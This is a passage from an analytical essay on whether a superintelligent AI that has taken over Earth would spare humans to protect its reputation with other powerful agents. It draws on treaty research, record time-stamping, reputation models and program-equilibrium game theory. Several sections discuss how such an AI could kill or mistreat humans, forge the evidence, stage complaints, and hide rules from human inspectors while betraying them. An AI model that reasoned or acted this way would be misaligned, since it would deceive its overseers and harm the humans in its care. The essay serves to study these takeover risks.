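An example with invented numbers makes the second condition clearer. Suppose the burden of keeping an agreement in a given year is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and is the same for all of a state's agreements. The state values its treaty with a weak neighbour at 10 and its alliance with a great power at 95. In an average year, it has a 5% chance of abandoning the great power. If the great power learns that the state has just broken its treaty with the neighbour, it can infer that this year's burden is above 10, which raises the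 chance of being abandoned only to about 5.6%. But if the state had broken an agreement it valued at 95, the great power would know that the state no longer found their alliance worth keeping either.

If a state places no value on its dealings with a weak neighbour, a great power learns nothing when the state breaks an agreement with that neighbour. A misaligned superintelligence might likewise place no value on its dealings with humans. Downs and Jones find it disconcerting that reputation protects strong states the most, although they need that protection least. When a weak agent is betrayed, other equally weak agents have the most to learn from it.

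The theory assumes that observers know roughly how much a state values each relationship, and that states have no general habit of keeping their word. Downs and Jones reject the idea of such a habit because states' reliability varies so much from one field to another. An AI could be more consistent across fields than a government. If some AIs kept every promise as a fixed rule, an AI that broke even one promise to humans would show that it was not one of them.

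New states are also an exception. They have no long record showing where they are reliable and where they aren't, so a breach anywhere does more damage. Potential partners also tend to test a new state with modest agreements before risking larger ones. A superintelligence meeting its first equals would be a newcomer too, like the inexperienced eBay sellers whom charity pledges helped most. Downs and Jones expect the effect of being new to wear off quickly as other evidence accumulates.

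*Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) reports a survey experiment on whether a state that breaks one treaty is trusted less to keep a treaty on a different subject. In the experiment, 1,098 Americans read about an imaginary treaty in which South Korea promised the United States not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some read that South Korea had kept the treaty, and others that it had broken it by mistreating captured North Korean agents. Confidence that South Korea would keep a new treaty, on protecting historical artefacts in wartime, was 23.3 percentage points lower among those who read about a breach.

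Other respondents read about the same breach but a different new treaty. Americans trusted South Korea 4.7 points more on artefacts than on prisoners, and 10 points more on trade tariffs than on artefacts. Some of that rise may come from a belief that tariff treaties are easier to keep, but many respondents said they saw the subjects as unrelated.

A parallel survey asked 1,000 South Koreans what they thought Americans would believe. The respondents expected the breach to damage trust over tariffs about as much as trust over artefacts. If powerful AIs similarly overestimated how much mistreating humans would damage other agents' trust in them, they would treat humans better than was needed to earn that trust. But a superintelligence would probably predict other agents' reactions more accurately than the public does.

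The experiment can't separate the effect of cruelty from the effect of breaking a promise, because South Korea had promised the United States that it would treat the prisoners well. An AI that killed humans might not have made any promises.

### What the weak reveal about motives

In 1997 the political scientist Andrew Kydd made a different argument, which doesn't depend on promises. Governments often can't tell whether a rival only wants to be safe or would exploit others whenever it could. Kydd suggested looking at how the rival treats its own minorities and its weak neighbours. A powerful state might leave another great power alone just out of fear. It has little to fear from a minority or a small neighbour, so its treatment of them is better evidence of what it wants.

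Kydd's argument that others learn more from a betrayal when the victim is less able to resist seems to contradict Downs and Jones, who think others learn less when the victim matters less to the state. Both can be right, because they concern different traits. If an AI exterminates humans, another superintelligence learns little about whether the AI would honour a profitable trade agreement with an equal. But it does learn how the AI treats those who can't stop it, and it should care about that if it might one day become weaker than the AI.

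Scholars usually describe the penalty for breaking a treaty as exclusion from future treaties. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that a state which breaks its security commitments also signals a threatening lack of restraint. Other states might then fear it even if they never planned to sign an agreement with it.

The end of the Cold War is the most promising case for Kydd's view. In the early 1980s, President Reagan believed the Soviet Union would lie and cheat to get its way, and American officials doubted it would honour an arms agreement. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet government released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986. It also increased the number of exit visas it gave to Soviet Jews from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. Jack Matlock, the senior Soviet expert on Reagan's National Security Council, later wrote that the Soviet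 foreign minister's changing attitude to human rights probably did most to convince Secretary of State George Shultz that their goals were compatible.

Reforms like these are a safer way to begin building trust than disarmament. A country that gives up missiles is in danger if its rival doesn't do the same, so even a peaceful government may be afraid to go first. The Soviet government could let people emigrate without leaving itself open to attack. An AI could likewise spare humans before it trusted anybody, although humans might pose some danger of their own.

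In later work, however, Kydd identified a missile treaty signed in December 1987 as the first important costly signal of Soviet intentions. The arms negotiations and the reforms happened at the same time, so it is hard to say how much trust each produced. The American public and government also cared about the dissidents and would-be emigrants themselves, and would have welcomed their release even if it had implied nothing about Soviet foreign policy.

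Other Cold War cases count against the idea that governments look for kindness. In 1958, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, began a crackdown on Egyptian Communists. American officials, who had compared him to Hitler only months earlier, took it as a reason to repair relations. When right-wing dictators elsewhere brutally suppressed Communists, American officials also saw this as a sign that those governments would cooperate with the United States. In each case, Washington learned something from how a government treated people in its power, but it was looking for evidence of a common enemy.

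An AI would therefore need to know whom its audience disliked, and the answer might be humans.

Four survey experiments in the dissertation *Do Costly Signals Matter?* give Kydd's argument more support. Telling people how a state treated its ethnic, religious or racial minorities changed how threatening they thought it was and which policies they favoured towards it. So did telling them how the state treated other countries suffering from poverty or conflict. People were also slow to relax when an adversary made conciliatory gestures and quick to respond to threats. This matches the earlier argument that an AI could lose much more trust by killing humans than it would gain by sparing them.

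The dissertation explains these reactions partly by human psychology, because a purely rational observer might be expected to ignore good treatment of a minority, which may require little sacrifice from a government. Kydd's reasoning suggests that paying attention to such treatment could be rational. A superintelligence might not share human psychology, so it would react similarly only if Kydd is right about what the treatment reveals.

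### Do abusive governments pay for it?

Governments do sometimes punish others for abuses, as many did by imposing sanctions on South Africa under apartheid. Downs and Jones doubt that such penalties have much to do with lost trust. If partners trusted a government less, they would protect themselves by cooperating less wherever another breach would hurt them most. Instead, governments usually apply pressure where it will hurt the offender most, because they want to force it to change its behaviour.

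They are also selective. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record, but it did not also threaten to shut China out of environmental or arms agreements. Most other states made no threats at all. During the Cold War, an abusive government that was useful against the Soviet Union could expect more cooperation from the United States than a less abusive government that was not useful.

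A rival that wanted to help humans could threaten an AI until it stopped mistreating them, but this kind of coercion could protect humans only while they were still alive. If the AI had already killed everyone, the rival might still punish it as a warning to others, but only if the rival cared about humans or about similar victims elsewhere.

The public gives more weight to how the weak are treated than governments do in their foreign policy. In surveys in France, Britain and the United States, people rated their approval of a foreign army or rebel group on a scale from 0 to 1. Average approval was about 0.55 to 0.60 among those who read that the group had obeyed the laws of war, and about 0.35 to 0.40 among those who read that it hadn't. In most cases, those who read that it had obeyed them were also more willing for their government to give it economic aid, but support for sending troops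 stayed fairly low. People approved of lawful fighters partly because they thought them morally right, and an AI that didn't care about morality would not share that reason.

In experiments published in 2025, foreign governments' denials and claims about mitigating circumstances made both the American public and diplomats from around the world less willing to punish alleged aggression and human rights abuses. Rebuttals by international organisations countered the denials but only partly offset the claims about mitigating circumstances. An AI that had wiped out humanity could cite the danger humans had posed as a mitigating circumstance, and no human would be left to dispute it.

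### The treaties with Native American nations

A strong state's promises to peoples who can no longer enforce them are a harder test. The United States ratified about 368 treaties with Native American nations between 1778 and 1868, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. Over that period, the country grew from a new republic with an exhausted army into a power that no Native nation could hope to defeat.

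The political scientist Arthur Spirling used a computer to compare the wording of about 600 treaties and agreements between the United States and Native nations from 1784 to 1911. He then placed them on a scale by how harsh their conditions were for the Native signatories (*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, 2014). The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the Native nations weaker. Historians had often seen 1871 as the turning point, because Congress ended formal treaty-making that year and gave the House of Representatives more say in later agreements, but Spirling found little evidence that this changed the terms in practice. His original article, *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), attributes the harsher terms to the country's growing economic and military bargaining power.

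Spirling's scale measures what the treaties demanded, not whether the United States kept them. Bunk's *Ely Parker’s Ambivalent Legacy* reports near-universal agreement that the country violated its treaties. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, another part of their book's online supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky use this history to argue that humans often fail to honour agreements with a much weaker side. They acknowledge that European colonisers mostly kept some of their deals, and that some of the tribes involved still exist.

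The reputation argument depends more on whether anyone else held the broken promises against the United States, and other Native nations did. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how settlers kept moving onto land guaranteed to the tribes by treaty. The government feared a war and sent General Josiah Harmar to remove the settlers, but more kept coming. By 1786, the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Shawnee and several other nations had formed an alliance, the United Indian Nations.

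Downs and Jones's theory predicts this response, because these nations had every reason to think that the United States valued its promises to them no more than those it had already broken. Their response mattered much less to the American government once they could no longer fight a serious war, and by the 1820s the government was imposing harsher terms. An AI might similarly worry about its reputation among weaker agents during its rise and stop worrying once it was secure.

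The opinion of European powers and lenders would be a better guide to how equals react. Americans seem to have treated their promises to Native nations separately from their promises to lenders. In the 1830s, the federal government forced the Cherokee and other nations off land that treaties had guaranteed to them. In the 1840s, American states agreed to repay their foreign creditors, even though those creditors could not sue them in federal court. The economist William English, whom Downs and Jones cite, attributes the repayments largely to the states' concern for their reputation. Neither the tribes nor the creditors could count on a court to enforce what Americans owed them, but the creditors could refuse to lend again.

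The comparison is imperfect, since the federal government made the treaties and the individual states owed the debts. It also shows what American politicians expected lenders to care about, and they may have been wrong. A better test would be whether investors in London charged the federal government higher interest after it broke a major treaty. Alliances provide little evidence, because the United States had no formal military ally in Europe for most of the nineteenth century.

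Even if European governments ignored the broken treaties, superintelligences might not ignore the extermination of humanity. Britain, France and other European powers also had colonies, and some had broken promises to weaker peoples too, so American conduct did little to distinguish the United States from other powers. If most superintelligences had spared their makers, one that had killed its makers would stand out much more.

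## Could others check how an AI had treated humans, or could it forge the record?

An AI that had killed its makers would stand out to other powerful agents only if they could learn what it had done. A superintelligence that had taken over Earth would control nearly all the evidence of what happened there and would have a motive to tamper with it.

### What an observer would need to know

An observer could verify that humans survived more easily than that they live well. It would be harder still to verify that they would be free to say so if they were living badly. The observer would also want to know that all this had been true throughout the AI's rule, because an AI could kill eight billion people, keep their genomes, and raise a new, contented population when it noticed visitors approaching.

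The proposal that AIs might preserve their progenitors includes a blunter version of the worry, from a friend of the author: "What if we were just nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras?" In that case, the AI would have altered people's brains so that they seemed happy however it treated them. The author has no strong answer and calls this one of the weaker links in the argument. The best reply given is that an AI that really treated humans well would want others to be able to confirm it, so it might invite outside observers or build records that last.

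How much an observer needs to know depends on why it is asking. A civilisation that cared about humans would want to know all of this. One that only wanted to know whether the AI destroys weaker species would just need to check that humans had survived and that the AI hadn't massacred them earlier. An AI would most want to hide a massacre, because killing humans could lose it far more trust than sparing them would earn.

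### Witnesses, traces and light

The most obvious evidence is living people. An observer could interview them in private, take some out of the AI's reach, and compare their stories. But the AI could threaten the witnesses beforehand, raise them on a false history, or alter their brains. A witness who believes a false history would pass a lie detector. Another superintelligence might find marks of tampering in people's brains, but the AI would have had much longer to study them.

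Complaints would be more convincing than praise, because an AI that silenced people would presumably start with the ones who complained. If every AI presents its humans as delighted, observers learn nothing from their delight. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026), a paper on online ratings, cites a 2009 model by Kartik in which lying is costly and senders still bunch together at the highest messages. (An AI that understood this could stage a few complaints.)

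Physical traces are harder to stage. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, explain that the earlier events that determine an event, and the later ones it determines, fix its place in history. This is why experts can date a paper document and spot tampering. People who had lived on Earth for a million years would leave graves, ruins and layers of waste, and a forger would have to make all of these agree. A superintelligence might manage that, but it could more easily take Earth apart, move the survivors elsewhere, and tell visitors that the evidence was lost with the planet. The visitors couldn't tell whether it had done this to destroy the evidence or just to get materials.

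The AI can't take back the evidence carried by light that has already left Earth, because nothing can overtake it. A distant observer with a good enough telescope might see city lights, or see the Sun dim as the AI built collectors around it. But light from far away shows little about how people live, and the AI could keep the lights on in empty cities. Light also passes each place only once. An observer 1,000 light-years away could see a massacre that happened in 2100 only by watching in 3100. If it began watching in 3200, it would see Earth as it was in 2200, with whatever the AI had put there since the massacre.

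Someone else could also keep a copy of the record. Bayer and colleagues give the example of newspapers. Many libraries keep them on microfilm, so a forger would have to tamper with copies in many places. This doesn't help if the forger controls all the libraries. Once a single AI ran the planet, the only independent record-keepers would be agents it couldn't overpower, such as rival AIs, or probes that another civilisation had already sent.

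### Time-stamps

An AI could also try to make records that even it couldn't change later. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, worked out how to do this for ordinary files. Their method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, or fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint, so people can detect a change to the file by checking its fingerprint against the original one.

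In their first scheme, a client sends the fingerprint to a time-stamping service. The service returns a signed certificate containing the date and some details from the previous certificate, so the certificates form a chain. A dishonest service can't back-date a file, because the next certificate in the chain would have to contain details from the file's certificate, and it has already been issued without them. The service can't post-date a file, because the certificate would have to include details from requests that haven't arrived yet.

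The second scheme needs no central service. The fingerprint itself determines, in effect at random, which k people from a public directory must sign and date it. If a fraction ε of the people in the directory are corrupt, a forger has to try on average

(1/ε)ᵏ

different fingerprints before all the chosen witnesses are corrupt. If 90% of people are corrupt and each file needs 1,000 signatures, that is about 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts. If everyone is corrupt, the first attempt succeeds, and an AI that controlled everybody on Earth would be in that position. The first scheme has a similar weakness. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge that a forger could prepare an entire false chain, long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. A superintelligence could prepare one covering a million years.

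The AI would therefore have to tie its records to something outside its control. According to Bayer and colleagues, a record that reports an event nobody could have predicted must have been written after that event. To prove that a record existed before a given time, its owner has to use it to cause an event that others can observe. An AI could include measurements of a newly exploded star in its daily record of human life, then broadcast the record's fingerprint into space.

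The broadcast could be as short as one fingerprint. Bayer and colleagues combine fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one is left. That fingerprint could cover the daily records of eight billion people, and any of those people could later prove that their record was included by producing the record and 33 other fingerprints.

A time-stamp proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that its contents are true. An AI could film a staged scene and stamp it the same day. It could also stamp many versions of the day's events and later show visitors only the one it wanted them to see.

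Haber and Stornetta note that timestamps can still make a document more credible if nobody had the knowledge or the motive to tamper with it until long after it was stamped. A company that timestamps all its documents every day can't later rewrite the incriminating ones, and when it stamped them, it didn't know which ones those would be. But an AI that accepted the reputation argument would have a motive to tamper from the first day.

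A stamp also becomes doubtful if someone breaks the hash function it relied on. The owner can prevent this by using a better method to stamp the file and its old certificate together before the break. Over a million years the file would need restamping many times, and on a planet run by one AI, the AI itself would do the restamping.

A permanent record can still be unreliable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a registry that keeps feedback about AI agents on three blockchains, which are public ledgers that anyone can add to but nobody can erase. It launched in January 2026, and by mid-May it had more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback. The researchers flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as parts of coordinated groups of fake accounts. Once they removed those reviews, more than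 three quarters of the rated agents on two of the three blockchains had no valid feedback left. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost between about a quarter of a cent and five and a half cents.

### Noisy and erasable records

Suppose observers get honest but unreliable reports. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) models a long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones. The long-lived player is either committed to behaving well or is an ordinary selfish type, and the others see only noisy signals of what it does. If the player is selfish, and a selfish player wouldn't choose good behaviour in a single round, a good reputation can be very profitable at first, but the others eventually become certain that the player is selfish.

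In an example with invented numbers, observers receive a bad report 10% of the time about an AI that treats humans well, and 50% of the time about one that doesn't. If they are 99.9% sure that an AI treats humans well, one bad report lowers their confidence only to 99.5%, because they attribute it to noise. A selfish AI can therefore lapse once with almost no harm to its reputation. But if it keeps lapsing, about half of the reports will be bad, and after 100 reports observers will be practically certain that it mistreats humans. As Cripps and colleagues note, a reputation can be permanent if observers see everything, because the first lapse reveals that the player is selfish.

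This affects humans' quality of life more than their survival. Extinction would be too obvious to mistake for noise, but an AI could make people's lives slightly worse each century without any single report doing much damage to its reputation. The theorem also assumes that reports keep coming, and an AI that expected only one inspection could prepare for it. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if others keep having new reasons to be unsure about the player, for example because its type can change. An AI that could rewrite its own goals would give them plenty of reasons to be unsure.

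The economist Harry Pei has studied players who can delete entries from their records. He cites eBay, where 99.3% of reviews were positive although many buyers were dissatisfied, which suggests that some sellers get bad reviews removed. His paper *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a firm that serves one customer after another. An honest firm always supplies good quality and never deletes anything. An opportunistic firm chooses its quality each time, and deleting the record of a sale costs it less than supplying good quality. Customers see the remaining entries, but not how many are missing or how old the firm is.

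The opportunistic firm still has some reason to behave well, because a long good record suggests honesty. But if firms last a very long time, customers expect honest ones to have very long records, so they distrust any firm whose record is short. Earning their trust takes so long that the firm's average payoff is close to what it would get if nobody trusted it. This is true even when nearly all firms are honest. If an opportunistic firm could easily rewrite bad entries as good ones, it would never behave well.

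Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, extends the idea to two populations whose members meet at random and can delete entries from their own records. Members who live long enough almost never cooperate. Their standing never falls, because they can always delete the latest entry. Once their standing is as high as it can get, they have no reason to cooperate, and they spend most of their lives at that point. Very short-lived members don't cooperate either, because they have too little future to protect. Members with lifespans in between can sustain some cooperation, but only in games where cooperating is more worthwhile when the other player doesn't cooperate. A superintelligence could live for billions of years, so it would belong to the group that almost never cooperates.

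Both results depend on observers being unable to tell what is missing, but time-stamps make missing records easier to detect. If an AI had broadcast a fingerprint of its files every day but couldn't produce the files for one century, any observer who had kept the broadcasts would notice.

Observers can also allow for missing entries in a record. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models a seller whose bad feedback often fails to appear, and compares buyers who take its score at face value with buyers who know how much is missing. The seller gains from managing its score only because feedback is missing, so the gain depends on buyers failing to correct for the missing feedback. Superintelligent observers would probably correct for it.

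### When forging is cheaper than behaving well

Let C be what an AI gives up by treating humans well, F what it would spend on forging the evidence instead, d the chance that its audience detects the forgery, and V the value of a good reputation. Behaving well is the better choice when

C < F + d × V

Sparing humans would take so little of the AI's resources that it could be worth doing even if forgeries nearly always worked. Suppose sparing humans takes 1 unit of resources, forging the record takes 0.1, and the trust of other agents is worth 1,000. The AI should then behave well whenever the chance of detection is above 0.09%. An AI that had never met those agents could hardly be sure the risk was that low. It would also probably have done any killing early on, when it was least skilled at hiding the evidence.

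But if forgery were undetectable and took fewer resources than treating humans well, every AI that cared only about its reputation would forge its record. Observers who worked this out would ignore the record, so V would fall to zero, and such an AI would have no reason to spare humans or even to forge.

But a complete collapse would require near-perfect forgery. *Suspicious Perfection* also describes a 2021 model by Glazer, Herrera and Perry in which fake reviews slow buyers' learning but never stop it. If the same holds for an AI's record, forgery would weaken the AI's incentive to spare humans without removing it.

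Some facts about how an AI treats humans are also easier to fake than others. The simplest way to show visitors living humans is probably to keep some alive, but if the AI can alter brains, faking happiness and freedom may be easier than providing them. An AI that cared only about its reputation would therefore have a fairly strong reason to keep a human population, perhaps a small one, and a much weaker reason to let those people live as they chose.

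### Reading minds instead of records

Observers might not need the record if they could use mind inspection, which means judging an agent by its code or internal workings instead of its past conduct.

Inspection could offer a way out of the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by betraying the other although both would gain from cooperating. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before choosing. Two programs form a "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which makes it fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a meaningless comment to one copy's code would make the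 other betray it.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. If its proofs are sound, no other program can exploit it. But when two FairBots meet, each seems stuck until it can prove what the other will do.

A result in logic called Löb's theorem solves the problem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if statement S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Here, S is "both FairBots cooperate". If S had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof of S and cooperates. This works even if the two programs are written in different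 programming languages. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a computer-checked version of the theory for programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

Powerful agents that could read one another's code like this would have less need for an AI's history. How an AI treated humans is only a clue to how it will treat an equal, and reading its code could settle the question directly. Inspection would also make it easier for an AI to be selectively trustworthy, cooperating with agents who can detect or punish betrayal while exploiting those who can't. Barasz and colleagues designed a program called PrudentBot that does something close to this. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but betrays a program that always cooperates. They defend this by comparing the unconditional cooperator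 to a cold virus, which nobody feels obliged to repay for not making them sicker.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky compare such an AI to a used-car salesman who is honest only with customers who are mechanics. Humans can't read a superintelligence's mind, so it would have no reason to be honest with them.

Even if other agents could inspect the AI, those that cared about humans for their own sake would still want to know what it had done to them. They could find out from the AI's memories, unless the AI had edited them.

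Barasz and colleagues caution that their result assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and that the proofs might take intractably long to find. Language models can already do something similar with short programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that read and adapted to each other's code, and the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such games. But a superintelligence's mind would be vastly larger and harder to analyse than these programs.

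Partial inspection would help too. Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments that gave each program limited information about its opponent, and more information led to more cooperation. An agent that could read only part of another's mind might use the other's history to infer the rest.

Defenders of the reputation argument reply that an AI might refuse to let another agent inspect its mind. An inspection could reveal its abilities, goals and weaknesses to a stranger that might be more advanced, and the stranger's own display of honesty might be a trick. The AI could point to its surviving humans as evidence without revealing these things.

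This reply works well for strangers who meet in space, but less well for AIs on Earth, which may already know a lot about each other's design. Even strangers could get around the problem without opening their minds to each other. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that two superintelligences could supervise the building of a third that both trust, then hand power over to it in small steps. But the less capable of the two would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in the third, which is nearly as hard as inspecting the other directly.

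The reply also assumes that a history is harder to fake than a mind. A superintelligence that could show visitors a convincing false mind might also be able to show them a convincing false history. History is harder to fake in one respect, because an AI can replace its code without leaving a trace but can't call back light that has already left Earth. This helps only agents that were watching at the time, or that trust someone who was, and rival AIs on Earth are the most likely to have been watching.

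## Would rival AIs hold one another to treating humans well?

If several powerful rival AIs shared Earth and its economy, p(audience) and p(learns) could both be close to one. The doubtful step is p(responds), the probability that an AI would treat another differently after seeing it betray humans.

The favourable case starts from property law. Guive Assadi cites the economist Robin Hanson, who compared a future full of powerful robots to a foreign country where one plans to retire. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they should care more about whether the locals obey the law and leave other people's savings alone than about whether they share the retirees' values. Hanson's condition is that the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, makes a broader case for legal freedoms, arguing that AIs would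 have less reason to deceive people if they could pursue their goals openly within the law, and that this could build trust on both sides.

### Who might be next

Assadi tries to explain why AIs would keep to that law once they no longer needed humans. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the property in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a war. His main answer is that owners everywhere would wonder whether they were next, and would stop working and investing.

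Assadi illustrates the damage with Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he tells Daniel Filan (2026) that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse.

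Filan sees an important difference between these cases and a world where AIs do all the work. Alaskans and Russian peasants produced things, whereas humans in that world would only live off what they owned, so robbing them would not directly reduce production. An AI that still did useful work might also expect to be spared, because the robbers had taken only from those who did no useful work.

Assadi replies that useful AIs won't always stay useful. He imagines three grades of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. The A AIs still do some work, but better models will eventually replace them, and they will then live off their savings as humans do. If they have let stronger AIs rob anyone who doesn't work, they will be in danger themselves. So they have a selfish reason to object when a C AI robs humans.

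That reason depends on what rule the A AI thinks the robber was following. The robber may take from humans only, from anyone who no longer produces anything, or from anyone who can't fight back. If the A AI thinks these rules are equally likely, it sees a two-in-three chance of becoming a target once it is obsolete. But if the robber can convince it that only humans are at risk, it has no reason to object.

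The strongest AIs might never become obsolete, but Assadi suggests another reason for them to worry: weaker AIs might go on strike. Filan imagines an economy where the strongest AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40%, and humans do none. If the strongest robbed the humans, the weaker AIs might refuse to work for the same wages. Filan objects that the strongest could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could wreck those computers first, and that an efficient economy might always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs.

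The strike would protect humans best if they owned very little. If they held a thousandth of the world's wealth, a strike that lowered the value of everything else by slightly more than 0.1% would cancel the gain from robbing them. If they still held half, the strike would have to be devastating to do the same.

### Drawing the line at humans

AIs could remove this fear by agreeing that only AIs have property rights, as Soares and Yudkowsky expect. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that people never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently often ignored the property of humans from other cultures.

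American history suggests that such a line can hold. Assadi argues that expelling the Cherokee was a mistake even in selfish terms, because it worsened the wars with other tribes. But those tribes were possible victims themselves, and settlers kept trading land with each other. By analogy, the AIs most likely to object would be weak ones that thought they might end up on the human side of the line.

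Filan makes a similar point about pigs. Anyone who expects AIs to have power over humans one day has a reason to set an example now by treating animals better. Yet Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, although a larger share of them are vegetarian than in the general population. Assadi replies that most people have never considered how their treatment of animals might influence AIs, whereas AIs could hardly avoid thinking about their own successors. He also argues that pigs take no part in a norm against killing, while humans and AIs could share a system of property.

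Assadi's favourite example of such a system is Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand Amazon's software or legal structure, but Amazon doesn't seize his business. Assadi thinks people deny animals this protection mainly because animals, unlike humans, can't understand a bargain. The example is weaker than it looks, because Amazon has to obey a government it doesn't control, while AIs that had taken over would have no government above them.

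The line between humans and AIs could also be hard to draw. People and AIs might own shares in the same companies, and some people might exist as uploads, which Filan would count as human. AIs that had built their wealth alongside people would find it hard to seize only the human part without alarming anyone else. Assadi therefore cares so much about how gradually AIs arrive. The British colonisation of Tasmania, where the two peoples had no shared law, is the most plausible case he knows of in which taking everything was in the takers' interest. He fears something similar if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly confronts humanity. In January 2026, he put the chance of AI software improving itself explosively at 5–10%.

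### When the workers have no savings

AIs that fear becoming obsolete could also turn against property rights. Carl Shulman raised this problem in a 2008 exchange with Hanson, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Shulman imagines millions of copies of one emulated programmer, Alice, living on Google's computers. Competition keeps their wages close to what it costs to run them. When a new programming language makes their skills obsolete, investors train copies of another emulation, Bob, and Google prepares to evict the Alices, which would kill them.

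Shulman asks whether the Alices would resist. Many other emulations would expect the same fate and might join them in seizing wealth from its owners. He concludes that the owners would probably lose everything unless they had a reliable way to control the emulations.

Hanson replies that people in poor societies have often accepted early death and vast inequality without revolting. Owners could also replace emulations gradually, house those due for eviction far from each other, or promise them a retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world.

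Shulman worried about owners in general, human or not. But his workers and Assadi's have the same fear and respond in opposite ways, because only Assadi's have savings to protect. Assadi wants AIs to earn wages so that they have a stake in the system. If AIs can copy themselves cheaply, though, competition may push their wages down to the price of computing power, and they would then retire with nothing. They would have little reason to defend property, and humans who owned a lot and could not defend it would be an obvious target.

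Humans could also lose everything without anyone breaking the law. One online critic expects AIs to vote for taxes on land and other property, set higher than humans can afford. Suppose a family's savings grow by 3% a year and the tax takes 5%. The savings then shrink by 2% a year and halve in about 34 years, even if the family spends none of them. An AI company growing by 20% a year could pay the same tax and still expand. Since everyone pays the same rate, no working AI would take this as a sign that it would be the next to lose its property. Retired AIs with savings would object, but they would need enough votes to stop the tax.

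### Soares's cooperate-rock

Soares has a more general reason to doubt that AIs would punish one another for exploiting humans. He imagines a one-off prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock cooperates whatever the other player does, so a selfish player betrays it. He thinks humans would be like the rock if they released an AI without being able to tell whether it would keep its side of a bargain. They would have cooperated either way, so the AI would gain nothing by keeping its side.

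He allows one exception. Suppose an AI expects 10% of its opponents to be rocks and the other 90% to be punishers, which cooperate only with players that would cooperate with both punishers and rocks. The payoffs below are invented, and the last row adds a third kind of opponent, which doesn't care what happens to rocks.

| Opponent | AI's payoff if it cooperates with everyone | AI's payoff if it betrays rocks |
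|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2 | 3 |
| Punisher | 2 | 1 |
| Agent that doesn't care about rocks | 2 | 2 |

In Soares's example, cooperating with everyone earns 2 on average, while betraying the rocks earns 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. With these payoffs, the AI gains 1 over cooperating for each rock it betrays and loses 1 for each punisher it meets, so betrayal is the better choice whenever rocks outnumber punishers, no matter how many other agents don't care about the betrayal.

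Soares expects few agents to punish an AI for mistreating humans. He sees nothing especially virtuous about cooperating with a rock, which can't respond to how it is treated, and thinks that anyone who doesn't want to be exploited should stop behaving like one. He also gives wealthier agents more weight, because a poor agent has little to withhold as punishment.

His argument is strongest against the hope that an AI would give humans half of the universe it can reach, because punishers would have to offer it about that much in trade to make up for the loss. Merely sparing humans might take a billionth of the AI's resources, so a few punishers could be enough if their trade was worth more than that. Soares replies to requests for a single star that an AI can make a lot of paperclips from a star, and someone still has to compensate the AI for it. That is true, but the punishers would not have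 to be anywhere near a majority for humans to survive.

### Readable to peers, unreadable to humans

Even punishers might accept an AI's betrayal of humans if they could see that it would never betray them. Soares describes an AI that arranges this by leaving part of its mind too complicated for humans to follow. Human inspectors understand most of the rest, like what they see, and release the AI. Another superintelligence reads the difficult part and finds a rule that the AI will cooperate only with those able to discover that its password is "potato". The AI then cooperates with the other superintelligence and betrays the humans. Because such an AI is designed to be trustworthy only to some agents, its peers could not use its record with humans to predict how it would treat them.

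The trick has a drawback, because some potential partners might also struggle to read the difficult part and refuse to make a deal. Soares says he doesn't know how unreadable AIs would choose to be. Assadi doubts that they could read each other well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. If he is right, AIs would still have to predict each other from past behaviour, including how they treated humans.

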